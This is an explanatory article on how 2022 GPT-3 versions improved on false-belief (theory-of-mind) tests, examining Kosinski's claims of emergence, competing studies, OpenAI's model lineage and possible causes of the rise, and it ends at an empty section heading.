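# New abilities in the language models of 2022, and how to test for abilities that were not trained

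## Background: language models, false-belief tests and the meaning of "emergent"

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. One of the best known is GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI offered successive versions called text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and the later ones did far better on short stories in which a character believes something untrue. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s to find out when children begin to understand other minds. Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, scored text-davinci-003 at 93%, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) equates with the level of a nine-year-old; later re-measurements put the figure at 20%. Newer models have replaced these versions, but the dispute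 over their scores is still a good case for learning how to test a model for an ability that nobody set out to give it.

### How a language model learns

The program contains a neural network, which is a set of simple arithmetic units whose connections have adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters. Developers first set the parameters to random values, then train the network in stages.

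The first stage is pre-training. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in the text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next. It then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the true token would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of error, or loss, over a text of N tokens is

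L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the true token wₜ after seeing everything before it. A true token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. That is the whole exercise, and as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, remark, many people were surprised that it led to correct syntax, working computer code and factual recall. It could also plausibly lead to something useful for stories about beliefs. Novels and court reports are full of people who act on mistaken beliefs, and a network that captures this pattern will predict their next words better.

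A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which covers all later training. One form is instruction tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with good answers. It can then often follow instructions for tasks outside that set. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which instruction tuning lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the improvement in smaller models of a different design, though.

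In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. Either kind of post-training might teach a model something new, or might only make it use what it learned in pre-training. It is hard to tell which happened from a test score alone.

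### Theory of mind and the two false-belief tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe, want or intend. The phrase goes back to a 1978 article by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain that the word "theory" reflects the classical account, in which people hold something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and use it to infer the belief behind an action they see. Other psychologists think that people imagine themselves in the other's place, or read mental states more directly from what they observe. So "having" a theory of mind can mean giving the answers that people give, which is what the standard tests record, or reaching those answers by the same computation.

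*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most work on theory of mind in machines relies on two kinds of false-belief test.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the unexpected-transfer test in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith adapted it two years later with dolls called Sally and Anne, and many people know it as the Sally-Anne test. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) contains a short written version. Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room. While she is out, Michal moves the ring to box B. When Natalie comes back, where will she look for the ring? The right answer is box A, because she did not see the move.

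Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced the unexpected-contents test in 1987. An experimenter shows a child a crayon box that turns out to hold Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think is in it. The right answer is crayons. In the written version that Kosinski gave to language models, a character called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so the right answer is that she believes it holds chocolate.

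In both stories the test-taker knows more than the character does, so anyone who answers from their own knowledge will say box B, or popcorn, and be wrong. The belief has to be false because, if Natalie had watched the ring go into box B, the answer "box B" could come from thinking about Natalie or from thinking only about the ring. Experimenters usually also ask about the facts, such as where the ring is now, since a child who has lost track of the story may name box A by accident.

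*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) repeats a warning from theory-of-mind researchers that a test-taker can also pass false-belief tests by assuming that the character is always mistaken. A true-belief control detects this by changing the story just enough to make the character right. In the control, Natalie stays in the room, sees Michal move the ring, and will look in box B. A test-taker who assumes she is mistaken will answer box A and fail.

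### Putting a story to a model

An experimenter gives a model the story as a prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains a few solved examples, which guide the answer without changing the model's parameters. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains no solved examples, and the experimenter has not trained the model on the test. The test still counts as zero-shot even if the developer trained the model on the same stories, because the term covers only what the experimenter did.

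A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and researchers can read these probabilities directly. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) lists the probabilities that Kosinski obtained for the popcorn story. When the unfinished sentence was about what Sam could see once the bag was open, "popcorn" had a probability of 100%. After "She believes that the bag is full of", "chocolate" had 99%. After a less direct sentence about how delighted she was to have found the bag, "chocolate" had 82% and "popcorn" had 14%. "Chocolate" counts as the right answer in both of these cases, so a simple count of right answers would not show the difference between 99% and 82%.

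Probabilities can also show a tendency that is too weak to count as a clear answer. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), researchers gave GPT-3 stories in which someone moves an object, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the object's starting and final locations. GPT-3 gave the starting location a relatively higher probability when a character had not seen the move. Human readers showed the same effect, and GPT-3's predictions accounted for only part of it.

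If the model is to write an answer out, the program must pick a token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each token i. With temperature T, the probability of picking that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the network computed them. Lower values make the most likely token even more likely, and at zero the program always picks it. If the 82% and 14% above are probabilities at T = 1, the model would write "popcorn" about one time in seven and fail a story that it usually passes. At T = 0.5 the probability of "chocolate" rises to about 97%, and at zero the model always or almost always writes it. Havlík (2025) notes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that rounding in the hardware can introduce small variations.

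### Three senses of "emergent"

Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in these models as a by-product of their training. Researchers use the word "emergent" in several ways, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

The most widely used definition comes from Wei and colleagues, who adapted it from an idea in the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. They looked mostly at few-shot tasks and plotted scores against scale, measured by training computation and number of parameters. On an emergent task, scores stay close to chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. A standard example is adding three-digit numbers. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion,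 and 80% for one with 175 billion.

"Not present" here means not present so far. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM, a later Google model of broadly the same type with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance. Wei and colleagues also say that better training data may bring out an ability at a smaller scale. Their definition compares models of different sizes. Successive versions of one model may differ only in their training, and an improvement between such versions is not emergence in this sense.

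In a second usage, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of GPT-3's addition scores, which stay flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still includes both scale and the sudden jump in its definition, along with the objection that the jumps come from the scoring rule. A simpler problem, which Rogers and Luccioni (2023) point out in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, is that developers tend to build models at a few common sizes, such as 13, 70 and more than 150 billion parameters. With so few points on the curve, a gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump.

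In the third sense, an ability is emergent if nobody trained the model for it. This sense is closest to the claim about false beliefs. *Making sense of transformer success* describes theory of mind this way, as a function that nobody specified or built into the model and that arises while the network learns to process human language.

Whether an ability was trained is a separate question from whether it is missing in small models or appears suddenly. Suppose a firm builds four models, with 1, 10, 50 and 200 billion parameters, and puts the same 50,000 solved exercises in converting Hebrew dates to Gregorian ones into each model's training text. On new exercises, the models score 0%, 0%, 3% and 90%. Wei and colleagues would call the ability emergent because the small models lack it and the largest has it. The jump is also sudden, but the firm trained the models for this ability. Now suppose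 the firm had left the exercises out and the models had scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The ability would be untrained, but the smallest model would already have it, and scores would rise evenly from each model to the next.

Rogers and Luccioni distinguish two meanings of "not trained for". It can mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability, or only that the developers did not know such data was there. They give the example of ChatGPT producing plausible chess moves, which is unsurprising because the web contains many recorded games. The first claim is stronger and more interesting, but they think nobody has yet established it for any ability. Companies keep their training data secret, and even where the data is open, researchers lack a method for tracing an output back to the texts behind it. The same difficulty weakens the definition of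 "emergent" by scale, because if models of every size have seen material close to the test, the larger ones will learn more of it and score higher anyway.

### Objections from 2025

Critics in 2025 went further and argued that test scores are the wrong place to look for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, start from the word's meaning in physics. One could in principle follow the position and momentum of every molecule in a fluid, but a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, are enough in practice to predict how the fluid will behave. Emergence in this sense is the appearance of such a shorter description, and it needs no sudden change. For a language model, they would therefore want to see a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the ability without reference to the individual parameters. A jump in scores does not show that such a mechanism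 exists, since a half-written program also starts working suddenly when the programmer adds the last missing part, and nobody calls that emergent.

They require stronger evidence to call a behavior emergent in a trained system than in a fluid. Nobody adjusts water molecules one by one, but training adjusts every parameter to fit a mass of human writing, so an impressive result may only reflect what the training put there. One of the better candidates they discuss is OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without being given one, and the claim of emergence did not depend on model size. They are still cautious about this case because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network relied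 on it to predict moves.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, largely accept this standard and turn it into three checks. These are whether some small circuit in the network tracks the ability, whether interfering with that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour well enough for the individual parameters to be ignored. Most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been checked in these ways.

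Havlík, a philosopher in Prague, also complains that the definition by scale describes only the surface. If people had only ever built large models, he argues, nobody could say that an ability was missing from small ones, yet the large models would still have the ability and it would still have causes. But he thinks language models do have emergent abilities, as other complex systems do, and doubts that even a full account of every artificial neuron would let anyone work out what the whole network can do.

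In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He finds that neither sudden change nor unpredictability has been shown to be necessary or sufficient for emergence. His criterion is hard to use for testing a model because it includes almost everything. No single unit of a network can translate a sentence or follow a story, so every such skill of the network would qualify, including those its developers trained it to perform.

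The stricter standard is hard to apply to GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish the parameters of the 2022 versions, so outside researchers could not look for a mechanism. They had only the model's answers, some of the token probabilities and whatever OpenAI disclosed about the training.

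## How false-belief scores rose across the versions of GPT-3

The dispute over GPT-3 began in February 2023 with a preprint, a paper released before peer review. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to nine language models, six of them from the GPT-3 family. The oldest and smallest models solved almost none, while text-davinci-003 solved 37.

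### How Kosinski built the test

GPT-3's training text probably included the Smarties and Sally-Anne stories, so Kosinski had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 20 new unexpected-contents tasks and 20 new unexpected-transfer tasks. Each task had two variants, an original story and a reversed version. In one original story, a bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn, and in the reversed version, a bag labelled "popcorn" holds chocolate. For each variant, Kosinski gave the model three prompts, one about the facts and two about what the character believes. He counted a task as solved only if the model answered all six prompts correctly.

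Under this rule, a model that picked at random between the two candidate words would get all six prompts right in only one task out of 64. A model that can follow the facts but not the beliefs would pass more often. If it got both factual prompts right, guessed the character's belief once per story, and kept to that guess on the story's other belief prompt, it would pass one task in four.

The prompts are unfinished sentences, worded so that the next word gives the model's answer. Kosinski preferred "The bag is full of" to "The bag contains", which a model could correctly continue with "some" or "a lot of". He set the temperature to 0 and entered each prompt separately with the story, so that no answer could influence the next. He considered this harder than the usual test for children, who have dolls or pictures to look at and often only need to say yes or no.

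### Two stories in detail

The probabilities given earlier for the popcorn story came from text-davinci-003. Kosinski also used an indirect prompt, in case the model was completing the one that begins "She believes" without using the story. Writers often mention a belief because it is wrong, and the model might have learned that pattern. The indirect prompt omits the word "believes", describes Sam's delight at finding the bag, and ends with "She loves eating".

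To find out which sentences mattered, he gave the model the story one sentence at a time and measured the probabilities again after each one. On the factual prompt, the probability of "popcorn" rose from 0 to about 70% after the opening sentence, "Here is a bag filled with popcorn", then climbed towards 100%. The sentence about the misleading label did not lower it.

The indirect prompt about Sam gave a different curve. At first "popcorn" was more likely here too. As the story introduced the label and said that Sam had just found the bag and had never seen it before, the probabilities of the two words converged at about 50%. After the sentence saying that she cannot see what is inside, "chocolate" jumped to about 80% and "popcorn" fell to about 15%. Kosinski also added an ending in which Sam opens the bag and looks in, after which "popcorn" rose to nearly 100%. The jump to 80% is good evidence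 against simple word-matching, because the sentence that triggered it contains neither word.

In Kosinski's example of a transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The model gave "basket" a probability of 98%, both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look. For the sentence-by-sentence analysis, Kosinski lengthened the story so that Mark first moves the cat while John is watching. The model's probability that John would look in the basket was 80% after he put the cat there, and fell to 10% when he saw Mark move it. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat in his absence. A model that always predicted people would look where they last put an object would have been wrong after John saw Mark move the cat. That step works as a true-belief control, but Kosinski reported it for one story, and the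 40 tasks behind his scores had no such control.

Kosinski also shuffled the words of these stories into 10,000 random orders and followed each with the usual prompts. If the model were only reacting to which words occur, it should have done about as well as before. With the popcorn story, it answered "popcorn" to all three prompts 48% of the time. It gave the correct pattern for the original story in 5% of cases and for the reversed version in 1%. Since shuffling makes the two versions indistinguishable, Kosinski averaged these to 3%, compared with the 12.5% expected from choosing randomly between the two words. With the cat story, the model gave the correct pattern in 11% of cases and answered "basket" to all three prompts in 67%, possibly because the story mentions the basket three times and the box only twice.

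So word counts alone do not explain the answers. But shuffling destroys the grammar as well as the plot, so a model could also fail on the shuffled stories because it relies on a simpler rule based on word order, such as repeating what a label says whenever a character has just read it.

### The scores

In the February preprint, text-davinci-003 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or 92.5% overall, which Kosinski gives as 93% in one place and 92% in another. In Kosinski's March 2023 revision, which kept the same title, text-davinci-001 solved about 40% of the tasks instead of 30%, and GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, solved 95%. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) also gives the revised scores for the later models, including GPT-4.

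| Model | Release date according to Kosinski | February 2023 preprint | March 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | May 2020 | about 30% | about 40% |
| text-davinci-002 | January 2022 | 70% | 70% |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not tested | 95% |

Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the scores changed by about four tasks for text-davinci-001 and one for text-davinci-003 between the two editions. The revision was an early version of Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). It also used different data about children, and text-davinci-003 went from the level of nine-year-olds to that of seven-year-olds although its score had hardly changed. Its score dropped sharply only in the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), where it solved 20% of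 a stricter set of tasks.

The February results show two separate rises. The first came with scale, as in Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. Within the first generation of GPT-3, models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the false-belief tasks, while text-davinci-001, with 175 billion, solved about 30%. This rise is modest, because a model that followed the facts and guessed the beliefs could reach 25%.

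The rise from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-003 probably came from something in how OpenAI trained the later versions, rather than from model size. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of these versions, but Kosinski used outside estimates of about 175 billion parameters for all three. BLOOM, an open-weight model of 176 billion parameters released in July 2022, solved about 30% of the tasks, no better than text-davinci-001, even though it was as large as text-davinci-002 and, by Kosinski's dates, half a year newer. This result does not fit well with his remark that performance "clearly grows" with complexity and publication date.

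### Kosinski's explanation

Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind had arisen as a by-product of the models' growing skill with language. Readers need such an ability to understand much of what people write. To make sense of "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to keep three people's states of mind apart and remember that Akasha may not be happy. He also cited research showing that language ability and theory of mind are correlated in people, and that theory of mind develops late in those who have had little exposure to language. He saw no sign that OpenAI had deliberately built the ability in, or that anyone knew how to.

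The preprint does not test this explanation directly. Kosinski had no separate measure of the models' language skill, only their size and release date. The lack of any sign of deliberate training is also weak evidence when the developer keeps most of its training data private.

He considered a rival explanation, that the model gets the right answers without any theory of mind by using some unknown pattern in language. He thought this would be just as remarkable, because psychologists had worked with the tests for decades without noticing such a pattern, and if it exists, people might be using it too. This argument gives some reason to doubt the tests, but it does not make the by-product explanation more likely. A network that has read billions of words could easily find a pattern that the people who wrote the stories could not see.

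A few months earlier, in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) had examined the same kind of training text and reached nearly the opposite view. News articles, books and encyclopaedias leave out what writer and reader both take for granted. They tend to follow one main character and say less about what the others think and feel. A network also cannot learn from them why a writer chose one wording over another, or whether readers understood it. Sap and colleagues therefore doubted that training larger models on more such text would teach them to understand people, and their first results seemed to support that doubt.

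### Two tests from 2022

Sap and colleagues used two existing sets of questions. From one of them, SocialIQa, they took 1,954 questions about everyday situations, each with three possible answers. In one example, Aubrey is earning extra money by looking after Tracy's children for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. The right answer is to let Aubrey know that she appreciates it. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model with only pre-training, chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want. Even with up to 35 solved examples in the prompt, davinci got no more than 55% of the questions right. People score 84%, though Jones and colleagues note that this figure comes from only three participants.

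The other set, ToMi, is closer to Kosinski's tasks. A computer program generates short transfer stories and mixes in irrelevant sentences, such as one about a character who likes pumpkins. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. With solved examples in the prompt, davinci answered 90 to 100% of the factual questions correctly, but at most 60% of the questions about beliefs. It could evidently follow where the object was, but when it had only a few examples, it tended to name the object's latest location regardless of what the character had seen.

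ToMi is harder than Kosinski's test in one respect, because more than half of its belief questions ask where one character thinks another will search, while all of Kosinski's questions concern a single character's belief. ToMi is also less reliable. Sap and colleagues had to throw out about one question in seven because the program that generated the questions had marked the wrong answer as correct.

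For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Sean Trott, Cameron Jones and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, wrote new stories, as Kosinski's assistants did, and tested text-davinci-002. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 transfer stories, for a total of 192 passages. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean is out of the room in half of the versions and watches her in the other half, which serve as true-belief controls. The versions also vary which place is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Every passage mentions both places twice.

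An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong one. By this measure, text-davinci-002 scored 74.5%, where guessing would give 50%. When the answer was instead taken to be the model's single most likely word, text-davinci-002 scored 73.4% and davinci scored 60.4%. The smallest GPT-3 models did no better than chance.

Text-davinci-002 leaned towards the object's original location when the last sentence included the word "thinks", and towards its actual location when it didn't. The word therefore pushes the model towards the right answer in a false-belief story and the wrong one in a true-belief story. Kosinski was right to worry that mentioning a belief might give the answer away.

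Trott and colleagues also gave their passages to people, which neither Kosinski nor Sap and colleagues did. They paid 1,156 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, one dollar each to read one passage and complete its last sentence. They excluded 13 who were not native speakers of English, 513 who got at least one of two questions about the object's real location wrong, and 17 who completed the sentence with some other word. Of the remaining 613 people, 82.7% were right.

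That puts people eight points ahead of text-davinci-002, but the lead depends on the exclusions. With no one excluded, participants scored 55.8%. Leaving out only the answers that named neither of the two places raises the figure to 73.1%, slightly below the model's score. The stricter exclusions are still reasonable, because three quarters of the wrong answers to the two check questions named neither place, which suggests that many of these workers had not read the passage. The model also failed at least one of the check questions on 14% of the items.

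### How sharp the rise was

By Kosinski's dates, which are open to doubt, most of the rise took more than a year. False-belief scores rose from 30% or 40% in May 2020 to 70% in January 2022, then to about 90% later that year.

Only Sap and colleagues provide an outside check on that second step. In March 2023 they added an appendix in which they tested newer models on 400 random questions from each of their sets, this time zero-shot. For SocialIQa they compared the probabilities of the three answers, as before, and separately listed the answers as A, B and C and asked the model for a letter.

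| Test | Score from guessing | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, 40 tasks with six answers each | 1 in 64 | 70% | 93% |
| Trott and colleagues, 192 passages | 50% | 74.5% | not tested |
| Sap and colleagues, ToMi | 50% | 17 points above davinci | 19 points above davinci |
| Sap and colleagues, SocialIQa, by probability | 33% | 53% | 55% |
| Sap and colleagues, SocialIQa, by letter | 33% | no better than chance | 60% |

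Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are only two points apart on ToMi and on SocialIQa when scored by probability, but far apart on the same SocialIQa questions when asked to answer with a letter. Text-davinci-003 had probably become better at answering in the required form, since text-davinci-002 understood the situations well enough to score 53% by probability. This could explain part of the rise on any such test, although Kosinski's prompts required only the next word of a sentence, not a letter.

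The ToMi results are the hardest to reconcile with the by-product explanation. Both later versions did much better than davinci, which scored at about chance in the zero-shot test, but Sap and colleagues found that they had improved only on the factual questions. The models had become better at following the stories but not at working out what the characters believed. Even GPT-4 got only 59% of the belief questions right, in the same month that it solved 95% of Kosinski's tasks. The many questions about what one character thinks another will do may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it, since nearly half of the belief questions are of the simple kind.

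Text-davinci-002 seems to have done much better on Kosinski's new stories than on those of Trott and colleagues, though its scores were similar, at 70% and 74.5%. Kosinski's scoring was stricter because it required six correct answers in a row. A model that got each answer right 74.5% of the time, independently, would get six in a row right only 17% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because answers about the same story are not independent. One likely reason for the difference is that Trott and colleagues included true-belief passages. A model that tends to answer as if the character is mistaken loses points on those passages but loses nothing in Kosinski's test.

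The later versions of GPT-3 became much better at stories of the kind Kosinski used, and both other studies also found that text-davinci-002 improved on davinci. The evidence that the ability to track beliefs more generally rose sharply during 2022 is weak. It comes from nine more tasks solved out of 40, and the one other group that compared the same two versions found almost no difference unless it asked the models to answer with a letter.

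## Find out what changed between the versions

A newer version of a model can score higher for many reasons, and researchers can narrow them down by learning how the developer made each version. This is hard with GPT-3 because OpenAI described its models in scattered posts and documents, under names that did not reflect large differences between them. OpenAI withdrew all three versions discussed here on 4 January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer run new tests on them.

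### How the versions are related

OpenAI's fullest account was a web page called the model index for researchers, which it has since taken down. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the page. Its family tree includes two models that are missing from Kosinski's comparison: davinci, the original GPT-3 with only pre-training, and code-davinci-002, a code-writing model that OpenAI used as the basis for text-davinci-002.

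| Model | Starting point | Training that OpenAI added | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | pre-training | 2020 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | supervised fine-tuning | probably January 2022 |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3, details undisclosed | text and computer code | March 2022 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | supervised fine-tuning | March 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning from human feedback | November 2022 |

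Supervised fine-tuning was OpenAI's form of instruction tuning. It used answers written by people, along with model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Of the three versions, only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning.

Some researchers at first believed that the earlier models had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The confusion came from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT models. These had the same design as GPT-3 and differed only in their post-training, which began with written answers and ended with reinforcement learning. But OpenAI mentioned in a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its post announcing the models to customers, that customers were getting updated versions made with a "slightly different training method". The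 index later showed the difference.

The two steps that Kosinski measured were therefore quite different. Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, OpenAI kept the same kind of post-training but replaced the underlying model. The new model was trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code, and its text was more recent. In the discussion under OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a user cited documentation that gave June 2021 as the end of its training data, and remarked that it handled information from after the start of the covid pandemic well, while text-davinci-001 did not. Ye and colleagues found nothing in OpenAI's documents about other differences in how the two underlying models were trained.

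The main known change between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, by contrast, was reinforcement learning. Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI warned that models trained by the same method might have had different data.

### Kosinski's dates and names

Kosinski calls text-davinci-001 the "first edition" of the largest GPT-3 model and dates it to May 2020. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper that month, but the model in the paper was davinci. Text-davinci-001 is davinci after instruction tuning. OpenAI made its instruction-tuned models the default for customers on 27 January 2022, after more than a year of trials. That is the most likely date for text-davinci-001, although the announcement does not name it.

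Kosinski dates text-davinci-002 to January 2022, but it came later. OpenAI presented it as the latest GPT-3 when it introduced features for editing and inserting text. Both *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post from the time, and Analytics India Magazine date those features to 15 March 2022. Kosinski's date for text-davinci-003 is right, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* puts its release on 28 November.

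With these dates, false-belief scores rose from about 30% to 93% in ten months instead of two and a half years, and more than half of the rise came in the first seven weeks. But release dates are a poor guide to how fast an ability developed. Text-davinci-001 was a new release of a model pre-trained about two years earlier, so when text-davinci-002 replaced it, customers received those two years of OpenAI's work at once.

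Kosinski mistook text-davinci-001 for the original GPT-3, which matters more than the mistake about the month because it left him with no score for a full-size GPT-3 without post-training. His results therefore cannot show whether instruction tuning had already raised or lowered text-davinci-001's score.

The model names can mislead in two other ways. Kosinski's first abstract treats ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 as a single version, but Ye and colleagues list the model behind ChatGPT separately, saying that OpenAI developed it from text-davinci-003 and optimised it for conversation. The abstract also shortens text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002". OpenAI later gave that name to a different model, so anyone who tried to repeat Kosinski's experiment with "davinci-002" would be testing the wrong one. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the later model replaces two of the original GPT-3 models and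 was not trained to follow instructions.

### Was it a matter of size?

Kosinski's figure of about 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI never confirmed for the later versions, comes from a 2021 blog post by Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Gao was writing about the four models OpenAI released when it launched GPT-3, so his post doesn't establish the size of versions that came out a year later. OpenAI charged the same price for text-davinci-002 as for earlier davinci models, which suggests that it cost about as much to run and is weak evidence that it was about the same size. Kosinski also calls text-davinci-003 the largest of the models he tested, which is inconsistent with the estimates he used, since they make it no larger than text-davinci-001.

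If the three versions were about the same size, the rise between them was not emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense. But if OpenAI enlarged the model in March 2022 without announcing it, scale could have caused the rise. Scale would then have changed together with the training text and the code, and nobody could tell which was responsible.

Kosinski's results are nonetheless often cited as an effect of scale. *Making sense of transformer success* arranges them by model size: no theory of mind below 100 billion parameters, the level of a three-year-old at 175 billion, and the level of a seven-year-old in GPT-4, which it lists at over a trillion. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size either. The scores behind these ages come from a later edition of the preprint, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). In that edition, text-davinci-001 and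 text-davinci-002 each solved 10% of a stricter set of tasks, and text-davinci-003 solved 35%. If all three had 175 billion parameters, size cannot explain why text-davinci-003 solved more than three times as many tasks as either of the others.

### Rival causes

At least six things besides size could have raised the scores. Testing each one requires a different comparison, with everything else kept as similar as possible.

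| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Several sizes of one model, with the same training text and method |
| More text, or newer text | Models of one size, with different amounts or dates of text |
| Computer code in the training text | Two models of one size, one with code and one with ordinary text in its place |
| Instruction tuning | One model before and after, such as davinci and text-davinci-001 |
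| Reinforcement learning | One model before and after, such as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 |
| A better grasp of what the prompt asks for | The same questions in several forms, with and without solved examples |
| Training on material like the test | Familiar stories and newly written ones of equal difficulty |

Training on code is a plausible candidate. A program stores a value under a name, changes it, and uses it again many lines later, so a network that predicts code well has to keep track of what is stored where. That could help it follow a cat from a basket to a box, but it is less obvious why it would help with what John believes about the cat. The GPT-3 models aren't a good test of this idea, because davinci and code-davinci-002 differ in much more than training on code.

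The effects of post-training are easier to study. Ye and colleagues studied them by giving six models 21 sets of questions covering nine kinds of ordinary language task, such as finding names in a text or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Text-davinci-001 was weaker than the later models on most of them. Text-davinci-003 was about level with text-davinci-002 on most, but worse at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

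One task was to classify reviews by whether they praised or criticised a particular feature of a laptop. In zero-shot tests, text-davinci-001 scored 85%, text-davinci-002 scored 86% and text-davinci-003 scored 84%. Code-davinci-002, which had no instruction tuning, scored highest at 93%, although Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 questions. So post-training did not improve performance much on this task, and may have reduced it. OpenAI had seen such losses in its own tests and called them an "alignment tax".

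Post-training clearly makes a model respond to the question. Ye and colleagues ended their prompts for davinci with the word "Answer". When they left it out, davinci gave hardly any usable answers on most of the question sets. A tester could easily mistake this for ignorance. Kosinski's prompts were less likely to cause this problem because they are unfinished sentences, which a pre-trained model continues anyway.

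Similarly, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement described post-training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. OpenAI's reason was that this stage used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training. The Decoder reported a similar comment about text-davinci-003 by Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. He wrote that people preferred its answers, though it was not "fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model.

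The 2% figure is a good reason to doubt that post-training taught the model history or grammar. It is weaker evidence that post-training didn't teach the model to handle false-belief stories, because these follow a simple pattern that a model might learn from only a few dozen examples. OpenAI has not published its training requests, some of which came from its customers.

If OpenAI is right, the new underlying model should account for most of the rise, and reinforcement learning for little. Kosinski's February scores fit this fairly well, rising 40 points with the new model and 23 with reinforcement learning. But on the stricter tasks he used in August, the new model brought no gain, and the whole 25-point rise came with reinforcement learning. Those tasks required correct answers to many more prompts to earn any credit, so they could have hidden a real improvement from the new model. Still,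 the two sets of scores suggest different causes, and it would be unwise to base an explanation on either.

### Evidence from models with known sizes

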